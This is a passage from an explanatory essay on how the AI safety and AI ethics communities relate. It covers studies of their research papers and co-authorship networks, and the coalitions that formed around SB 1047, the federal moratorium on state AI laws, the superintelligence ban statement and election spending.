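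The interviews suggest that the groups keep apart for more ordinary reasons than dislike. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars, while another lost the grant for a planned experiment with people that would have cost $300,000. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about test scores and building AGI planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A woman who worked on theory avoided studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

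Bo and colleagues also warn against merging the fields for show. They coined the term "human-washing" for adding a few human participants to a study to make it look better grounded than it is. If conferences required research with human participants before technical researchers had learned how to do it, they would probably get a lot of bad studies.

### A space between fields

Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as a community held together by shared beliefs and methods. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper presented at a sociology meeting in August 2026, instead describes it as a space between fields, where universities, AI companies, non-profits and governments meet. Sociologists call such a space a trading zone, because groups can keep their own aims while exchanging things such as knowledge, money or reputation.

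The sociologist Gil Eyal and his colleague Anna Thieser presented the idea at Stanford in March 2025, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). They had studied 168 job advertisements on the 80,000 Hours website. Employers wanted people who combined academic rigour with a taste for industry innovation, and who thought independently but worked well in a team. The work was also contradictory, since safety staff help to advance the technology whose risks they are meant to reduce. The 2026 paper argues that this ambiguity is useful because it lets organisations cooperate without first agreeing on what safety is, though critics might see it as a sign of confusion or dishonesty.

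*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by Thieser and another doctoral student, maps co-authorship across 200 papers that people in AI safety regard as important. They chose the papers by hand because they worried that keywords would misrepresent such a fragmented subject. More than 95 percent of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10 percent listed more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60 percent of the authors who did most to link the others. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but wrote them largely among themselves.

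Readers of the post objected that 200 papers were too few. They also suspected that fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from elsewhere, made universities look more central than they were. Choosing papers that insiders admire also makes a connected network more likely. Even so, the map makes it harder to treat AI safety as a single closed group. Some divisions within the field, such as the one between companies and universities, may affect a researcher's daily work as much as the division between AI safety and AI ethics. Thieser and her co-author did not map ties to ethics researchers, so it is unclear how easily an ethics researcher could join the exchange.

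### Hostility or indifference?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closest to measuring how the camps treat each other. They collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from each side. The ethics half contained every paper from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so for that half they combined a collection of peer-reviewed papers with work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

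A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two questions. One was how far the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and the other was how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores below 3 as low, which gave four kinds of paper. They could not obtain the full text of 19 papers, and the rest divided as follows:

| | Combines the fields' concerns little | Combines them a lot |
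| --- | --- | --- |
| Discusses the other field little | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| Discusses it a lot | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension between the fields, but low scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on a narrow technical fault is classed as disengaged simply because the other field isn't relevant to its topic. Some disengaged papers also mention the other field. About 25 percent of ethics papers and 40 percent of safety papers refer to the other field, usually in passing.

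Hostility may be even rarer than the 32 papers suggest, because even a polite paper counts as "radical confrontation" if it discusses the other side's views at length without combining the two sets of concerns. One example is a paper arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do. This is a reasonable objection, and safety researchers could answer it.

The small categories are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, agreement was at first only moderate (0.48 on one question and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores. But hundreds of papers would have to change category to alter the overall picture.

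Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from the ethics side. This fits Häggström's impression that the calls for silence came mostly from that side. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two sets of concerns, but often without discussing what ethics researchers think.

Papers that discussed the other field closely often dealt with value alignment. Safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those should be. About 30 percent of the bridging and confrontational papers discussed moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. No bridging or confrontational paper covered making models robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

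A count of research papers will miss a lot of hostility, because reviewers discourage insults and the fiercest exchanges took place on Twitter, in interviews and in open letters. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out social media and forums such as LessWrong, so people who never attack the other camp in print may still despise it. The papers do show how researchers spend their working time, and very few spend it attacking the other camp.

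Most researchers in the two groups therefore ignore each other, and much of this is probably the ordinary indifference of specialists. None of the three studies compared safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and speech recognition, whose researchers may ignore each other just as much. A truce between the best-known figures would be welcome, but it would change little for most researchers, who weren't part of the quarrel. An engineer whose toxicity filter works badly for speakers of African American English would still need to learn about the problem, and neither group's conferences are well arranged for that.

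## How did fights over AI law rearrange the alliances?

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics could mostly ignore each other, but campaigners had to deal with the other camp once legislators began writing rules. Each group had to support a bill, oppose it or take no position, and some ended up on the same side as people they had spent years attacking.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model had by then. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harms" (Kohler, 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Such harms included an attack with biological weapons, or a cyberattack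 on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, sponsored the bill with two groups from other backgrounds. Sneha Revanur had founded one, Encode Justice, at fifteen to fight a 2020 ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with risk scores like those ProPublica had investigated. The other, Economic Security California, campaigns on economic power. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes its director, Teri Olle, who said the bill was about who sets the standards, because the people now deciding could "fit in a minivan". Technology critics had been asking that question for years. The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster to make researchers less dependent on AI companies.

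Other supporters had concerns unrelated to extinction or computing clusters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA wrote to the governor in favour of the bill. An account by the bill's backers on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that the union mainly feared AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, and that it would have supported almost any law against AI. Elon Musk also endorsed the bill, although it would have applied to his own company.

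Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed Wiener's California AI bill. They argued that a law should deal with harm from the use of AI, not the development of models, and OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. But more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They included Jan Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, and the head of legal at Musk's xAI. Anthropic at first asked Wiener to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before a disaster, which annoyed safety researchers at another company. After he accepted some of its changes, Anthropic gave the bill measured support.

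The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the fiercest opposition. Lovely, who supported the bill, found that the firm had made claims the text contradicted. Its partners said developers would have to certify that nobody could use their models to cause harm, but the draft required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The firm also said it was defending small start-ups, though few of them could spend $100 million on training a model.

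Some objections were stronger, including one from Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. She worried that the shutdown rule would harm "open" models, which anyone can download and adapt. Other developers might not build on a model that its maker could be forced to shut down, and universities, which rely heavily on open models, would suffer most. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Wiener dealt with much of her objection by amending the rule to cover only models under the developer's control.

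### The discrimination bill that failed the same summer

The critics were divided over SB 1047. Alex Hanna of DAIR told KQED that California's lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk and too little to discrimination. She would rather they had considered a ban on face recognition in criminal investigations. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality, also thought the state's laws had "gaping holes", but called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. They disagreed about whether a partial gain was worth having, a question that didn't depend on their views about superintelligence.

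Gordon had lobbied for another bill, AB 2930, which dealt with the harms critics care about most. It would have made developers assess their systems for discrimination, and fined companies $25,000 each time they used a discriminatory one. A Senate committee cut housing, finance, insurance and health care from the bill, leaving only employment, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI also lobbied against this bill, as did Microsoft and nearly a hundred companies outside the AI industry, including a health insurer, a dating app and Pfizer. The AI companies' opposition to both kinds of rule fits poorly with the view that the industry promotes fear of catastrophe because rules about present harms would cost it more. It fits even less well with the companies' own recent statements that they wanted lawmakers to regulate uses instead of models. The bill on uses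 also drew more opponents, since many more businesses use AI than build it.

SB 1047 passed both houses in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His reasons, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), resemble the critics'. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills he had signed that month on "specific, known risks". Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, had similarly complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, and she listed discrimination among the real ones.

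Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, which is a better reason to extend a law to those models than to have no law. But he accepted that there was a problem to solve, and said California could not wait for a catastrophe. A year later he signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which makes companies publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protects employees who report such risks.

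### A third party, hostile to both

An opinion article published by CalMatters (2024) blamed some of the most vehement opposition to SB 1047 on "effective accelerationists". The name, a play on effective altruism, began as a joke on Twitter in 2022. Accelerationists see little difference between the two camps, since both would slow AI down. Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed the ideas he considered enemies of progress. According to Prospect, they included "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back a technology until it is known to be safe.

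Accelerationists have a serious argument for this. If AI can help cure diseases, people die with each year of delay, and nobody can name those who would have been saved. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful product but usually not for delaying a good one, so regulators have a reason to be too cautious. Accelerationists add that strict rules protect large companies and that China will not wait. The argument about delay is strong for medical software, where people can compare the harm from delay with the harm from mistakes. It is much weaker for a machine that might kill everyone, including the patients it was meant to help. It also gives someone wrongly accused of fraud by a faulty program no reason to put up with it, since correcting the program would hardly delay a cure.

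Accelerationists gained allies in government when Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours. David Sacks, a technology investor, became Trump's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined the White House staff. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

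### What the new names kept

Until then, politicians had used the word "safety" to keep the two camps together. Biden's order put civil rights, jobs, biological weapons and the training of very large models under "safety", and Wang takes this as a sign that several communities had given the word their own meanings. Officials also used safety to justify limits on selling advanced chips to China, although Wang points out that rivalry with China may increase the danger as well as reduce it. Chen thought the wide meaning was simply good politics, because a politician in office needs a phrase that several interest groups can accept.

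A boundary object stops holding groups together when whoever controls it no longer wants to include them all. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, including fraud and images of child abuse, but ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The institute also kept studying how AI might escape human control, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. AI safety research therefore continued under the new name, but the institute no longer covered bias, aSubject central to AI ethics.

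In the United States the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But the center kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and was also given the job of examining foreign models for hidden flaws. Those who had warned Albergotti that a broad definition would let conservatives dismiss all of it as "woke AI" were partly right, since officials dropped the part they thought was woke but kept most of the rest under another name.

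### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans later tied the clause to $42 billion in federal money for broadband, so that a state could lose funds by enforcing its AI laws. Microsoft, Meta and two White House advisers, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, wanted the clause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

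Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, had suggested the idea in 2024. R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back* explains that he took it from a 1998 law that barred states from taxing internet transactions. He feared that differing state rules would hold American companies back against foreign rivals. This fear is reasonable. By mid-2025, 43 states had passed 131 AI laws, according to CalMatters (2025), and a small company can't easily follow all of them. But Congress had no law to replace them, so the moratorium would have left many harms unregulated for ten years.

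The opponents disagreed about almost everything else:

| Opponent | What they wanted to protect |
| --- | --- |
| Data & Society | State action on discrimination in public programmes and on software that sets rents |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Redress for patients whom an AI system denies life-saving care |
| Angela Paxton, Republican state senator in Texas | A new Texas law on children and AI |
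| Seventeen Republican governors | The powers of the states |
| Safety groups | The chance to pass state laws on catastrophic risk |

Data & Society explained why it opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a list that Senate Democrats published. The Leadership Conference gave its reasons in a sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. More than 140 civil society groups and the House Freedom Caucus, on the far right of the Republican party, also opposed the moratorium, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported. So did the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the industry's leaders,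 also opposed it, writing in *The New York Times* that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, tried to save it by agreeing on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others contacted her office in outrage, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

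The vote count exaggerates the agreement. By then everybody knew the moratorium would lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The coalition's second win, that December, is better evidence of its strength. Republican leaders tried to put a similar provision into the annual defence bill and gave up. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, the second defeat might matter more than the first. Trump then bypassed Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

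### Conservatives against the machine

The conservative opponents are new. Woolf describes a Republican party divided between technologists, such as Musk, Andreessen and Peter Thiel, and populists, such as Bannon and the Georgia congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene. The populists' reasons include chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, unemployment, and religious objections. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, makes the religious argument that if God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, nobody should build something to supersede them.

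Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, says the attempt to create a mind greater than a human one is among "the most blasphemous endeavors". His book attacks transhumanism, as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres do. Gebru and Torres trace it to eugenics, while Allen thinks its followers are building an idol. They all blame the same wealthy men in California, though neither side has shown much interest in the resemblance.

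Steinhauser's organisation opposes the division between the camps. Its communications director told Woolf that people's concerns fall into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats, and the group campaigns on both. Its advertisements carried different messages for different political audiences, which is ordinary in campaigning but means that supporters may not know what their allies believe.

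### Hinton and Bannon sign the same sentence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. So did Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Pope's adviser on AI, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. More than 71,000 people have signed.

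They could agree partly because the text is so short. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists dangers including people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom, dignity and civil liberties, and extinction, so a trade unionist, a libertarian and a safety researcher can each find a reason to sign. Discrimination, the critics' central subject, is missing unless a reader counts it under civil liberties.

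Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. He argued that scientists can't agree that a superintelligence is safe without studying something close to one, so somebody would have to be allowed to build it, and he feared this would lead to a government monopoly. The statement does leave that problem unsolved, though the signers might answer that it was meant to show how many people oppose the race, and that governments have in the past agreed on aims before working out inspections. But the two former national security officials and the libertarian-minded signers would probably disagree over who should hold the monopoly.

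In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write such a ban into law. Sanders had come to the subject through the issue of jobs. In October 2025 his staff warned in a report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the bill the government would impose the pause, whereas executives who only endorsed a slowdown that September were sued for colluding.

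The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Any ban of this kind faces that problem, because a law that covers the steps toward superintelligence may also cover products on sale, while one that covers only the finished system comes too late. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since named a narrower goal as a priority for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. That is easier to describe, but companies already use AI for much of their programming, and someone would have to decide when that help counts as self-improvement.

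### Money in the elections

On August 26, 2025, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. Woolf reports that they meant to target politicians sceptical of AI in the 2026 elections.

The larger network, Leading the Future, opposed Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress, as a warning to others. Bores had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable models that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. He lost to Micah Lasher. In defeating Bores, who was worried about catastrophe, the group helped a candidate who might do the industry more immediate damage, because Lasher supports a moratorium on new data centres and Bores does not. Ball remarked that it wasn't crazy to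 think the group should have backed Bores, according to an article republished by Encode (formerly Encode Justice). The article also reports that Leading the Future's election-night statement did not name Bores and stressed the group's support for "strong and smart guardrails".

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Money from two leading AI companies was now on opposite sides. While OpenAI's co-founder was paying for the campaign against regulation, OpenAI itself had pledged $10 million to a committee on children's safety and was, as of April 2026, its only funder. The company had entered the fight over children's safety with a ballot proposal to rival one from the campaigners at Common Sense Media. The labels "insider" and "critic" are of little use in predicting who funds what in these fights,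 and a company's rivals and legal exposure are better guides.

### Does the public take sides?

Most people do not seem to be split the way the experts are. In a survey published with the superintelligence statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI before it is proven safe, according to figures Greg Colbourn quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. Thirty percent thought such AI should never exist, according to Transformer.

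Similar majorities worry about more immediate harms. In a poll for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 77 percent agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, and 73 percent thought AI should not replace meaningful relationships, while 15 percent took the opposite view. Campaigners commissioned both surveys, and few people would disagree with a statement against exploiting children. But the Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on AI, found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also feared both immediate and more distant harms.

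None of these surveys required people to choose between warnings about AI, which is the choice that divides the experts. Someone who agrees with every warning may still vote on rents or immigration, and a poll can't show which warning they would give up first.

### Who remains apart?

Writers who describe the debate now usually divide it into three groups. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of manifestos, distinguishes people who fear existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars. A web essay, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, also has three groups, but it defines the critics by their worry about power, and so puts Gebru and Kate Crawford with the conservative writers Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren were on the same side of an AI bill. Justen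 has his own connection to the debate, because his employer gets money from Coefficient Giving.

The votes of 2024 to 2026 suggest five groups:

| Group | Main fear | What it asks of lawmakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety campaigners | Loss of control, catastrophic misuse | Rules for the largest models, or a ban on superintelligence |
| Technology critics | Discrimination, surveillance, corporate power | Limits on how companies and officials use AI |
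| Populist conservatives | Harm to children, jobs and human dignity | Freedom for the states to act |
| Accelerationists | Delay, and defeat by China | One light federal law in place of state laws |
| AI companies | Costly or conflicting rules | Different things, depending on the company |

Some critics refuse to join the safety campaigners even when they share an opponent. *Humanity's Gambit* summarises Emily Bender and Hanna's book as saying that doomers and accelerationists are two sides of one coin. If they are right, a critic who helps to ban superintelligence also helps to advertise it. Chen has a different concern, that campaigning under the word "safety" would win the critics little more than audits.

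Roger McNamee, an investor who became a critic of the industry, thinks companies started talking about doom because they had to raise trillions of dollars and needed their product to look revolutionary. He told Woolf that a statistical process applied to old data cannot threaten humanity's existence, except perhaps by putting everyone out of work and causing a revolution. Some safety writers have been disdainful too. They cheered Blackburn's stand against the moratorium but thought she was worried about the wrong things, such as children.

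### What happens after the vote?

These alliances have outlasted a single vote, but so far they have mostly been united by what they oppose. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, saw "solidarities that maybe didn't exist before" in the defeat of the moratorium. In remarks published by the institute, she added that it is easier to agree on what nobody wants than on what everyone wants.

A civil rights lawyer and a safety researcher can join in opposing a federal ban on state AI laws even if they want different state laws, but to pass a law together they have to agree on its contents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with catastrophic risks, while a separate California bill on discrimination failed. SB 1047 came closest to a joint programme, since it included a public computing cluster and had support from unions, but it still left out what Hanna wanted.

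The industry's next offer may test the alliance more than the last one did. Thierer worries that a populist movement now threatens the data centres themselves, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, so companies have a reason to make concessions. Concessions can shrink a coalition, as when the campaign against nuclear fallout lost many of its members once the tests moved underground. Blackburn said in 2025 that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws on children's safety and online privacy. If one bill included those laws and overrode the states' other AI laws, she might well vote for it, and the civil rights groups and safety campaigners would have to oppose it without her.
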